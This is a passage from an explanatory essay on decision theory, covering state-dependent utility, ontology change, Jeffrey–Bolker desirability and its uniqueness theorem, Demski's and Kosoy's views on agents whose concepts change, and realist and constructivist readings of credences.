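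| | Probabilities of rain and dry weather before | Value scales before | Probabilities of rain, dry weather and snow after | Value scales after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ben | 1/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 3/4 | 4/15, 8/15, 3/15 | 3/2, 3/4, 1 |
| Dan | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 4/15, 8/15, 3/15 | 3/2, 3/4, 1 |

Multiplying each probability by the value scale of its state gives all three people 1/2 and 1/2 before the discovery, and 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 after it, so they choose alike both before and after. Ana and Ben keep the ratio of their probabilities for rain and dry weather, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but Dan does not, because he comes to think dry weather is twice as likely as rain. An observer who assumes state-independent utility will conclude that all three have followed the rule.

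From choices, the observer can therefore confirm only that the products of probability and value scale have kept their ratios. To conclude that the probabilities have also kept their ratios, the observer has to assume that the value scales of the surviving states have done so. This assumption is weaker than state-independent utility. It holds for Ben, who cares more about prizes in the rain, but to the same degree before and after the discovery.

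The rule about outcomes depends much less on convention. An observer can infer the relative size of value differences from choices within a single state, and so could tell if Ana's values for the old prizes had become 1, 6 and 7. The rule about risks requires assuming that a prize is worth the same however the coins land, but few people would dispute that.

### Three explanations of the grocer's bets

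When the prize was a crate, the grocer was indifferent between betting on a warm summer and betting on a cool one. When the prize is ripe fruit, the grocer is indifferent between winning two crates' worth if the summer is warm and winning one crate's worth if it is cool. This change has at least three possible explanations.

**Beliefs changed.** The grocer used to think that the two kinds of summer were equally likely and that crates were equally good after either. Thinking about ripeness led the grocer to look into the weather, and the grocer's probability of a warm summer fell to 1/3.

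**Crates always varied in value.** The grocer always gave a warm summer a probability of 1/3, and crates were always twice as useful after one, though the grocer had never asked why.

**Ripe fruit varies in value.** The grocer has always thought warm and cool summers equally likely. After a warm summer every shop has ripe fruit, so it sells for half as much as after a cool one. A crate also contains twice as much ripe fruit after a warm summer, so it is worth the same after either.

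| Explanation | Probability of a warm summer, before and after | Value of a crate after a warm summer relative to a cool one, before and after | The same ratio for ripe fruit, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs changed | 1/2, then 1/3 | 1, then 2 | 1 |
| Crates always varied in value | 1/3, then 1/3 | 2, then 2 | 1 |
| Ripe fruit varies in value | 1/2, then 1/2 | 1, then 1 | 1/2 |

Other possibilities also fit the bets. If the grocer's present probability for a warm summer is q, the bets fit as long as a crate is worth (1 − q)/q times as much after a warm summer as after a cool one, and ripe fruit is worth (1 − q)/(2q) times as much. With q = 0.4, for example, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, so neither prize has a constant value.

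The observer can learn something by offering the old bets again. In the original example, the grocer is still indifferent between a crate if the summer is warm and a crate if it is cool. If only the grocer's beliefs had changed, the grocer would now prefer to bet on a cool summer. The first explanation therefore works only if the value of a crate also changed, by exactly enough to offset the change in belief. That would be quite a coincidence, but the grocer's choices don't rule it out.

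The grocer's bets are also a problem for Dietrich's theory. If the states are "warm summer" and "cool summer" in both contexts, the grocer violates Axiom 4, because which summer the grocer bets on depends on whether the prize is a crate or ripe fruit. The inferred probabilities also violate the rule about events. Yet under the second and third explanations, the grocer's beliefs have not changed.

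An observer could reconcile the grocer's choices with the theory by supposing that the grocer's states have changed too. The grocer may now divide each kind of summer by whether fruit ripens early or late. The old states would then no longer be among the grocer's states, so the axiom and the rule would not apply to them. Whether the grocer violates the theory therefore depends on which states the observer thinks the grocer has in mind.

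### Bets that mix crates and ripe fruit

After the change, the observer can offer the grocer a choice between the two prizes. Suppose two tickets pay only if the summer is warm, one a full crate of ripe fruit and the other some number of ordinary crates. The grocer is indifferent between them when the second ticket pays 1.25 ordinary crates. If both tickets pay only after a cool summer, the grocer is indifferent at 2.5 ordinary crates.

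Both tickets in a pair pay in the same state, so the state's probability and value scale multiply the values of both prizes equally and do not affect the comparison. The choices therefore reveal how much ripe fruit is worth relative to crates in each state, and show that the two prizes cannot both have a constant value across states.

But all three explanations already imply these rates of exchange. If we double the value of both prizes after a warm summer and halve the odds of a warm summer, the grocer still makes the same choices, including those between mixed bets. Choices between mixed bets therefore fix the relative value of the two goods within each state, but not how their values in one state compare with their values in another.

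They also reveal only the grocer's present values. Before the change, the grocer had no concept of ripe fruit, so a crate of perfectly ripe fruit would have seemed like any other crate. The observer therefore cannot find out what the grocer would have exchanged for ripeness at that time.

### A prize that survives the change

An observer can learn more from a prize that the grocer understood both before and after the change. Suppose this is a jar of jam. Let o be the grocer's odds of a warm summer, meaning its probability divided by that of a cool one, and let m be the value of jam after a warm summer relative to a cool one. Bets paid in jam reveal the product o·m. If o₀ and m₀ are the quantities before the change and o₁ and m₁ those after it, the observer can calculate

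(o₁·m₁)/(o₀·m₀).

If m has not changed, this equals o₁/o₀, the factor by which the grocer's odds have changed. The observer doesn't have to assume that jam is equally good after either summer, only that any difference is the same as it was before.

For example, if bets paid in jam imply odds of 1:2 both before and after, the grocer's beliefs have not changed. This rules out the first explanation but not the other two, since jam may be equally valuable after either summer or, like ripe fruit, worth half as much after a warm one. If the implied odds had instead fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, the grocer's actual odds would have halved. The probability of a warm summer might have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, or from 2/3 to 1/2.

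The assumption about m can fail. A grocer who starts thinking about ripeness may realise that jam sells better when ripe fruit is scarce, which would lower m. A prize unrelated to fruit, such as a cinema ticket, would be better. The observer could also try several unrelated prizes and check whether the implied odds all change by the same factor. Even that would not be conclusive, because a change in the value scale of a whole state affects every prize equally, as Dan's case shows.

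### The argument that values are unrecoverable

These difficulties suggest a general argument:

1. An ontology change removes the outcomes that served as constants.
2. Without constants, choices do not separate probability from utility.
3. Choices are the only evidence about an agent's probability and utility.

If all three premises are true, it seems that nobody can recover an agent's values after its ontology has changed.

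The first premise is true of some changes, such as giving up phlogiston. But in Karni and Vierø's theory every old outcome remains after the change, and jam is still an outcome after the grocer's discovery. An observer can also still offer crates, although the grocer now sees them as a mixture of ripe and unripe fruit.

The premise also assumes that the old outcomes were constants. Nothing in the grocer's earlier choices showed that a crate was equally good after either summer. The observer assumed it, and could now make a similar assumption about ripe fruit. If values can't be recovered without proven constants, they couldn't be recovered before the ontology changed either. The change itself can, however, prevent an observer from comparing the agent's earlier and later bets, because that comparison requires a prize the agent understands in both ontologies.

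The second premise holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot influence the states. It fails for some agents that can influence the states or that judge acts by their worst case. For agents that can influence the states, Drèze and later Baccelli, both writing on moral hazard, give conditions under which choices separate probability from utility without assuming that any prize has a constant value. Mononen gives such conditions for cautious agents.

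An ontology change can make those conditions harder to meet. Suppose Ana can seed the clouds and so raise the probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4. With two states, these two probability functions are enough to fix her beliefs and value scales. Now suppose she splits rain into light and heavy rain, which she thinks equally likely whether or not she seeds. Her two probability functions are

(1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (3/8, 3/8, 1/4)

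for light rain, heavy rain and dry weather. If a rival description multiplies these probabilities by factors k₁, k₂ and k₃, they still add up to 1 whenever k₃ = 1 and k₁ + k₂ = 2. Her choices still fix the probability of rain as a whole, but not how she divides it between light and heavy. The same split would cause trouble for Mononen's method if a cautious agent were unsure how likely rain was but certain that half of it would be heavy.

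Even where the second premise holds, the argument's conclusion is too strong. The observer cannot recover the value scales and value levels of the states, but the agent's choices still reveal its values within each non-null state, in the new ontology as in the old one.

The third premise is a restriction on method that many economists adopt, and Baccelli argues for giving it up. An observer might also use the agent's answers to hypothetical questions, or knowledge of where its beliefs came from. Accepting the premise also makes it hard to establish that an ontology change has happened at all.

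### Choosing an ontology for the agent

On one of Dietrich's two interpretations, the states and outcomes in each context are "ascribed to the agent by the observer". The observer might base them on the agent's choices, but most of the possible evidence is of other kinds: how someone has presented the decision, what the agent reports, common sense, evidence about the agent's brain, or the options available.

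The ontology that an observer ascribes to an agent affects whether the agent's preferences seem to change. Dietrich's axioms imply that an agent ranks two acts the same way in every context in which it conceives of both. But an observer who describes the options in finer terms than the agent's may see the agent choose one option in one context and the other in another. One observer will report that the agent's preferences have reversed, and another that they are stable but the agent now sees the options differently.

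In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 would survive each treatment, and the other read how many would die. The numbers were equivalent, but 18 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second preferred radiation. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) explains this difference without attributing inconsistent preferences to anyone. Some people may not recognise that "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die" describe the same outcome, so the two wordings would present them with different decisions.

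Blume and colleagues' agent ranks instructions, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM shares; otherwise buy Google shares". If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, it can be represented by states, outcomes, a probability and a utility, so the states and outcomes are part of the representation rather than given in advance. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) takes up the same concern, that the states and outcomes in a theorist's model may not be the ones the agent has in mind. It builds a set of states out of sentences in a language and uses the same set for outcomes.

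Ahn and Ergin avoid the difficulty by indexing preferences to the list of events presented to the agent, which an observer can read. They stress that this list is not meant to capture how the agent thinks of the world. For example, a patient may have thought about laminotomies long before seeing them in a contract.

Choices put a lower limit on how fine an agent's ontology is. A grocer who will pay more for a crate of ripe fruit than for an identical-looking crate of unripe fruit must be able to tell them apart in some way. But choices put no upper limit on it, since a grocer who notices the colour of the labels but doesn't care about it will choose like one who has never noticed. So a grocer who used to pay the same for both crates and now pays more for the ripe one may have just learned about ripeness, or may have known about it for years and only now begun to care.

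## Does it help to drop the division into states and outcomes?

Savage's agent assigns probabilities to states and values to outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this division and assigned both probability and value to *propositions*, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "it rains", "I have an umbrella" or "I take the bus". States, outcomes and acts are all propositions, and acts differ from the others only in that the agent can make them true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for the theory, which is now named after both men.

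### Ranking propositions

The *desirability* of a proposition X, written V(X), measures how welcome the agent would find the news that X is true. If X can be true in several mutually exclusive ways, X₁, X₂ and so on, its desirability is their average, weighted by how likely each is given X:

V(X) = Σ P(Xᵢ|X)·V(Xᵢ).

The umbrella is worth 5 in rain and −1 in sunshine. If its owner thinks the two equally likely, "I have an umbrella" has a desirability of (½ × 5) + (½ × −1) = 2. The theory needs no special device for state-dependent utility, because "I have an umbrella and it rains" and "I have an umbrella and it is sunny" are different propositions, each with its own desirability.

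The value of the grocer's crates came from the same kind of averaging, which stopped at ripe and unripe fruit. Here the averaging never stops, because Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be split into more specific ones. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses Savage's example of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so even the value of the swim depends on what the agent believes.

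The agent's preferences are a ranking of all the propositions it considers possible. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave conditions under which some probability and desirability fit such a ranking. The ranking must be consistent, have no sudden jumps, and satisfy two further axioms.

*Averaging* applies to any two propositions A and B that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" must rank between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" must be equally good.

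*Impartiality* lets us compare probabilities without bets. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, C is better, and no two of them can be true together. If A is less likely than B, the agent will prefer "A or C" to "B or C", because C makes up a larger share of "A or C". If A and B are equally likely, the agent will be indifferent. Impartiality requires this test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever C we use. It serves the same purpose as Savage's P4, and Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

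### Why the theory needs no constant acts

Savage's agent has to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields a refreshing swim where there is no water. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, and combines them only with "and", "or" and "not". "I have a refreshing swim, and there is no water" is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't rank it. Jeffrey's theory therefore doesn't have to assume that an outcome is available in every state, or that it is equally good in every state.

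Savage's theory also requires the agent to imagine gambles that would change how the world works, such as Broome's example of a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent keeps the probabilities it already gives to propositions. To consider "A or B", it only has to judge how likely each is, given that one of them is true.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a 2025 comparison of the two frameworks, sets two requirements for describing an agent that is part of the world it thinks about. *Richness* means the model includes every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* means the model leaves out anything the agent thinks impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework meets both requirements, but Savage's fails richness because the agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and austerity because the agent must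 rank acts it thinks nobody could perform.

Not everyone considers richness an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi's objection that people should not assign a probability to doing something while they are still deciding whether to do it.

Austerity also changes the problem of null states. The agent leaves any proposition it thinks impossible out of its ranking, so every ranked proposition has a probability above zero. If the political expert thought the dreaded candidate's victory likely but not certain, "the candidate wins" would rank far below "the candidate loses", even though money would be useless after a victory. The ranking would also contain information about how likely each result was.

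### What still varies

The ranking does not determine a single probability and desirability. To see why, let Q(X) = P(X)·V(X). If X and Y cannot both be true, the probability of "X or Y" is P(X) + P(Y), and by the averaging formula its Q is Q(X) + Q(Y). We can therefore mix the two quantities and still have two quantities that add up in the same way:

P′(X) = d·P(X) + c·Q(X) = P(X)·(cV(X) + d),

Q′(X) = a·Q(X) + b·P(X).

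Dividing the second by the first gives the new desirability:

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b)/(cV(X) + d).

Bolker's uniqueness theorem states that the new pair fits the same ranking if and only if three conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0, which ensures that V′ rises whenever V does.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". This makes the probabilities add up to 1.
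- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X in the ranking, which keeps all the probabilities positive.

Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding. They think dry weather and rain are equally likely, and assign them desirabilities of 1 and −1, respectively. A dry day may be warm or cool, and they think these are equally likely too. Let a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
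| Dry and warm | .25 | 1.5 | .325 | 1.154 |
| Dry | .5 | 1 | .6 | .833 |
| Dry and cool | .25 | .5 | .275 | .455 |
| Dry or rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | .5 | −1 | .4 | −1.25 |

For dry weather, P′ is .5 × 1.2 = .6 and V′ is 1/1.2 = .833. For rain, P′ is .5 × .8 = .4 and V′ is −1/.8 = −1.25. The order of the five propositions is the same under V and V′, and the probability-weighted averages still hold: (.6 × .833) − (.4 × 1.25) = 0. An observer who knew the couple's whole ranking could not tell whether they thought dry weather and rain equally likely, or thought dry weather more likely but were also more upset by rain.

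The two descriptions disagree about which propositions are likelier, as well as about exact probabilities. A warm dry day and a cool dry day are equally likely under P, but the warm day is likelier under P′. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. Every proposition can be split into more specific ones, so there are infinitely many, and two probability functions that ranked them all in the same order of likelihood would have to be the same function.

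Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal part P and vertical part Q, an idea Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. The slope of an arrow is the proposition's desirability, and joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Rotating the whole diagram keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as no arrow ends up pointing left, which would mean a negative probability.

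In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork is in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the left path is worth −.5 and the right path .5. The traveller gives each path a probability of one half in either world. Going left therefore has a desirability of .25 and going right −.25.

If we apply the same transformation as for the wedding, the figures become .238 and −.263, so going left is still better. But the path is now evidence about the world, because the probability of Left World is 57 per cent if the traveller goes left and 42 per cent if the traveller goes right. An observer who knew that the traveller considered the path and the world independent could rule out this description. In this example, independence holds only if c = 0.

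### How much less freedom than in Savage's setting

Once we fix a zero and a unit for desirability, only c is left to choose. In Savage's setting, with n non-null states, we can choose n − 1 of the probabilities as we like and adjust the value scales to compensate.

| | Savage's acts | Jeffrey–Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of changing the probabilities | Any, if non-null states stay above zero | Multiply each by cV(X) + d |
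| Possible probabilities for one event | Anything between 0 and 1 | Often a narrower range |
| Relative probability of two equally desirable propositions | Open | Fixed |
| Whether the agent would rather the day were wet or dry | Not in the data | In the data |

Probabilities must stay positive, which limits c. Suppose the best proposition in the couple's ranking has a desirability of 2 and the worst −2. Then c must lie between −.5 and .5, so the probability of dry weather must lie between .25 and .75, whereas Savage's setting would allow .01 or .99.

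The factor cV(X) + d also depends only on how desirable X is, so the ratio of the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions stays the same. Broome notes that if a proposition is exactly as desirable as T, its probability cannot change. If the couple don't care which song the band plays first, their ranking fixes how likely they think each song is. This recalls Ramsey's ethically neutral event, but here the agent's ranking shows whether a proposition is neutral.

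Like prize-state lotteries, the ranking can distinguish Ana, Ben and Carla, because it compares wet days with dry ones. It would also show whether the paralysed man's wife wants him to recover.

But these are preferences between pieces of news, and most don't correspond to choices, so Baccelli's doubts about "impossible choices" apply here too. An observer who relied on choices alone would learn only how the agent ranks the propositions it can make true.

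The ranking also contains less information than preferences over prize-state lotteries. Those lotteries vary the chances of rain, while Jeffrey's agent compares propositions only at their actual probabilities. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the weaker uniqueness to this difference in information.

However, in a talk named after Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) called Impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The axiom imposes much of the structure that gambles would have supplied, even though the agent never has to consider a gamble.

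### Why unlimited desirabilities restore uniqueness

If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be zero. With c = .2 and d = 1, the probability of a proposition with a desirability of −10 would be multiplied by (.2 × −10) + 1 = −1, which would make it negative. A smaller c also fails, but at a lower desirability, such as −2,000 for c = .001. A negative c fails in the same way for very desirable propositions. With c = 0, the second condition makes d equal to 1, so P′ = P and V′ = aV + b. The probability is then unique, and the desirability is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

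Both directions are necessary. If desirabilities have no upper limit but never fall below −2, then c = .2 is allowed, and it gives new desirabilities that never exceed 5. So when a scale is unlimited in only one direction, its lack of a limit is partly a product of how we describe the agent. Broome observes that such a scale need not mean the agent finds anything extremely desirable.

Theories that allow arbitrary gambles usually exclude unlimited utilities, because otherwise a gamble over ever better prizes could have infinite value. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because the agent cannot assign new chances to the prizes.

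It is hard to tell whether a real agent meets the condition that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. An unlimited ranking has no best or worst proposition, but some limited rankings have none either. Jeffrey found an exact test, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque". No finite number of comparisons could show that an agent meets the condition.

Other methods also yield a unique probability. The philosopher James Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, and axioms connecting it to the agent's preferences. Bradley instead has the agent's preference ranking include conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I will have a ticket". Joyce's method does not infer beliefs from preferences alone, but Joyce does not think reasonable conditions on preference should be enough to determine an agent's beliefs.

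*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) connects the two frameworks. If we hold one of Savage's acts fixed, each state determines an outcome, and we can rank events by their conditional expected utility.

### Good news and good choices

An observer who relies on actual choices faces a further difficulty, because a sensible agent would not always choose the most desirable proposition. Broome describes two self-interested twins who think alike and can each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing.

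Suppose one twin thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will act as she does. Then "I act nicely" has a desirability of .9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has a desirability of (.9 × 1) + (.1 × 7) = 1.6. But whatever the other twin does, she does better by acting nastily. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news, which here is the nice one, while *causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects, which is the nasty one.

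Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory is sound as an account of how good things are, even if it fails as an account of what to do. *Subjective Naturalism* draws a related distinction between the framework and the rule for choosing, and notes that causal decision theorists can use the framework too. But if a twin follows the causal rule, an observer who assumes that she chooses the most desirable act will misread her ranking.

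### Demski's case for agents whose concepts change

Demski has also argued that the framework suits agents whose ontology may change. Demski criticizes the view that a utility function assigns a value to every complete physical description of the universe. An agent with such a function would have to calculate from the arrangement of particles whether anyone was happy, and would have to redefine the function whenever its theory of physics changed.

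In Demski's alternative, an agent values whatever it can think about, and propositions about chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks. The agent never needs a complete description of a world, because it can always add detail to the descriptions it has. Someone who learns about atoms can add propositions about them without rebuilding the rest of their beliefs and values.

Demski adds that an agent can evaluate its prospects even if no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. This utility function is uncomputable, because no finite record of days without a press shows that the agent will never press the button. But the agent can still assign probabilities, such as ½ to never pressing, ¼ to pressing on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility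 is 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to ⅓, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that ontology change is a real problem but thinks the framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirabilities, and then prove that agents of this kind perform well. Demski hopes to fill these gaps with *logical induction*, a theory in which an agent revises its estimates so that nobody can easily exploit inconsistencies between them.

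Kosoy also questions the button example. Suppose that whether and when the agent presses the button depends on whether and when a randomly chosen program stops running. The chance of a press is then a number that no program can calculate, so working with expectations doesn't help.

Kosoy's main reply is that an agent can keep its utility function and still learn new physics. The function can be defined in a *macroscopic* ontology, which consists of people and ordinary objects, while the agent learns ever finer models of how those objects behave. Kosoy suggests that if I care about people, my utility function includes some model of what a person is. Discovering that people consist of atoms changes my predictions about them, but not what my utility function is about.

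Demski doubts that human values stay within one such ontology. An economist's worldview and a hippie's may have few objects in common, and someone drawn to both has to do philosophical work to reconcile them, which they may never finish. Kosoy replies that people are only partly coherent, and that how their values change is a fact about them that we should learn from evidence rather than expect to derive from principles of rationality.

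### When propositions come and go

Demski's approach allows new propositions, but the axioms do not determine how desirable they are. Suppose the newcomer grocer gives "a crate after a warm summer" a desirability of .8, then learns that 80 per cent of the fruit is ripe. Averaging requires the weighted average of the desirabilities of ripe and unripe fruit to be .8. The grocer could assign 1 to ripe fruit and 0 to unripe, but could also assign .75 to ripe and 1 to unripe, which makes unripe fruit better. The grocer could also decide that .8 was wrong. The axioms constrain the ranking at any one time, and we would need something like Dietrich's rules to connect one ranking to the next.

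The value of c can differ between the two rankings, so an observer who compares them may find an apparent change in the probability of a warm summer that comes from the description. But if the grocer finds the news of a warm summer exactly as welcome as no news, both before and after, each ranking fixes that probability and the observer can tell whether it has changed.

An agent can abandon a proposition more easily if they had already considered that it might be false. A chemist who ranked "there is no phlogiston and my house is warm" above "there is no phlogiston and my house is cold" can keep that preference after giving up phlogiston. But if phlogiston was all the chemist cared about, everything that remains may be equally desirable to them. And a chemist who had never thought of oxygen will not have assigned it a desirability.

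Austerity creates a related problem. If an agent discovers that something it had left out as impossible can happen, it has no earlier probability or desirability for it to start from.

Kosoy's approach handles new details well if the agent cares about them only as a means to something it already values. If the newcomer's utility depends on income, ripeness is just information about what a crate will sell for. If it depends on the number of crates, learning about ripeness changes nothing, even if the newcomer would have cared about ripeness on reflection. The approach therefore depends on choosing the right macroscopic ontology from the start. It also needs a way to handle cases where the agent's model of something it values, such as a person, fits nothing in the world, or fits several things that the agent had never distinguished.

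## Is there a fact about which probability and utility are the agent's own?

Ana, Ben and Carla make the same choices between acts, although we introduced them as people with different beliefs and values. Their choices may fail to reveal these differences. Or an agent's probabilities and utilities may be nothing more than what its choices show, in which case all three are the same kind of agent described in different ways.

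### Constructivists and realists

*Constructivists* think an agent's preferences come first, and that its probability and utility are just a convenient summary of them. *Realists* think the probability describes the agent's *credences*, or degrees of belief, which exist independently of its preferences and help to cause them. Elliott describes this disagreement in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* and takes the realist side. Elliott suggests that credences are probably patterns of connections in the brain, which we identify by how they normally respond to evidence and affect behaviour.

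Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, regards constructivism as the orthodox reading of Savage and Jeffrey, but points out that people often apply decision theory as if realism were true. For example, a patient might estimate the chances and benefits of two treatments and choose the one with the higher expected utility, treating the probabilities and utilities as reasons for the preference. On the orthodox view, having those probabilities and utilities just means having preferences that match them, so if the patient prefers the other treatment, the probabilities and utilities in the calculation were not the patient's own.

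Easwaran also objects that many philosophers think beliefs should aim at the truth, and that it is hard to see what consistent preferences have to do with that. Savage's theorem also doesn't show that the probability it constructs is what the agent believes. Easwaran notes that Meacham and Weisberg criticise this assumption in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Easwaran instead starts with probabilities and utilities and works out which preferences they require. This can guide an agent who knows its own beliefs and values, but it doesn't help an observer discover them.

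Others are wary of explanations that rely on hidden mental states. The economist Machina imagines a scientist who explains someone's banana purchases by an "appetite for fruit". Nobody could test this explanation by looking for the appetite, even by cutting open the person's brain. Machina accepts utility and preference in a theory only as links in a causal chain that starts and ends with things we can observe.

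Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes the problem of measuring degrees of belief and desire from that of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. The ambiguity between Ana and Ben is a problem of measurement. Concluding that they have the same beliefs requires the further premise that choices can measure any difference in belief.

### Zynda's rival representations

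Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that an agent who can be represented as having subjective probabilities may not actually have them. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule for combining those degrees of belief with utilities.

Zynda's example replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. Ana's probabilities for rain and for dry weather, each one half, both become 5.5. These add up to 11, but they should add up to 10 because the day is certain to be either wet or dry. The new numbers are therefore not probabilities on any scale.

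We now value an act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the new number and then subtracting that utility once. A ticket is worth 12 to Ana, so a ticket that she receives only if it rains is worth (5.5 × 12) − 12 = 54, which is nine times its expected utility of 6. Every other act is also valued at nine times its expected utility, so Ana's ranking stays the same.

The philosopher Alan Hájek asked why we should prefer the probabilities to Zynda's numbers. The question matters for *probabilism*, the view that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. One answer is that the two sets of numbers express the same beliefs on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Hájek's "perhaps flat-footed reply" was that probabilism is defined by the standard axioms of probability, and numbers that don't add up properly violate them.

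Elliott responds that the axioms apply to functions that assign numbers, and credences are not numbers. Probabilism can therefore only mean that some probability function accurately represents a rational agent's credences. A function that is not a probability function could also represent the same credences accurately. Hájek's reply works only if we assume there is at most one correct way to put numbers on credences.

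### When two representations say the same thing

Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism, which differ in how many of the following descriptions of Ana they treat as equivalent.

| Description | Number for rain | Number for certainty | Value of a ticket only if it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
| 10p | 5 | 10 | 5 × 12 = 60 |
| 9p + 1 | 5.5 | 10 | (5.5 × 12) − 12 = 54 |
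| 10 to the power p | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16 to the power 12 = 1,000,000 |

*Numerical realism* accepts only one description as correct. Elliott thinks that students often assume this view, and that Hájek's reply depends on it.

*Scalar realism* treats the first two as equivalent. If we multiply all of an agent's credences by 10 and leave everything else alone, its preferences don't change. Most decision theorists already dismiss differences in the zero point and unit of utility for the same reason.

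On *structural realism*, Elliott's own view, all four descriptions are equivalent. Elliott compares credence to length. We normally measure length so that laying two rods end to end adds their numbers, but we could use a scale on which it multiplies them. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. On the new scale, the law would need a different formula, but the springs would behave as before. Similarly, the last two descriptions of Ana change both the numbers for her credences and the formula that uses them.

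Elliott proposes a test for when two descriptions with the same preferences are equivalent. Without it, we might seem able to make any two such descriptions equivalent by changing the formula, which would turn structural realism into constructivism. In expected utility theory, any probability function can be combined with any utility function. An equivalent theory must preserve this independence, and corresponding pairs of functions must produce the same preferences. Each new number must also depend only on the old number it replaces, and different old numbers must give different new ones. Zynda's description passes because it turns every 0.5 into 5.5, whatever the event and whatever the agent values.

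A rank-dependent description could give Ana a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, along with an attitude to risk that makes her treat 0.4 as 0.5. The natural interpretation is that this describes someone else, whose attitude to risk happens to cancel out unusual beliefs. Alternatively, the credence and the attitude to risk could together describe in more detail what the 0.5 describes. Even then, Elliott argues, the 0.4 is only part of what the 0.5 represents.

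### Why Ben is not Ana on another scale

The state-dependent description fails Elliott's test. A ticket is worth 12 to Ana in any weather, but 18 to Ben in rain and 9 in dry weather, and no function turns 12 into both 18 and 9. The credences fail too, because a function would have to turn Ana's 1/2 into both Ben's 1/3 for rain and his 2/3 for dry weather.

Elliott shows that we can't always translate an agent's utilities from one description to another, even when we can translate its credences. If an agent gives rain a probability of 1/3 and we describe it as giving rain 2/3, a function that swaps 1/3 and 2/3 can translate the credences. But to preserve the agent's choices, a ticket worth 12 in either weather would have to become worth 6 in rain and 24 in dry weather, and no function can turn 12 into both.

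Independence alone would not distinguish Ben from Ana, because we can translate her probabilities into his without knowing her utilities, and her utilities into his without knowing her probabilities. To translate her utilities, we multiply them by 3/2 in rain and by 3/4 in dry weather. To translate her probabilities, we divide them by the same factors and then rescale them to add up to 1. The translation fails only because each new number depends on the state as well as on the old number.

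Elliott's test is therefore convincing only if we can meaningfully say that a ticket is worth as much to Ana on a wet day as on a dry one. Realists can accept this, but someone who doubts that we can compare values between states has no reason to accept the test. Elliott also acknowledges that matching up the parts of the two theories differently might change the result, but finds it hard to imagine a sensible alternative. The test also shows only that Ana and Ben would be different people, not which of them an observer has met.

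Zynda considered a weaker realism, on which a feature of an agent's beliefs is real only if all the rival descriptions share it, and concluded that the only such feature is the order in which the agent ranks events by likelihood. But if we include state-dependent descriptions, they don't share even that order, because Ana thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and Ben does not. Elliott rejects the principle behind this view, because a feature can be real without appearing in every description. For example, adding lengths is meaningful on the metre scale, even though it is not on a scale that combines lengths by multiplying.

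### What each view says about the open question

A constructivist who considers only choices between acts would say that an observer of Ana and Ben has missed nothing, because all the descriptions summarise the same preferences. Choosing the description with state-independent utility is then a convention, as Karni said.

This is hard to accept in the case of the downhearted Mr Smith. On this view, he has no opinion about his wife's operation beyond the two-thirds chance that his bets imply, although he could tell her he thinks her chances are fifty-fifty.

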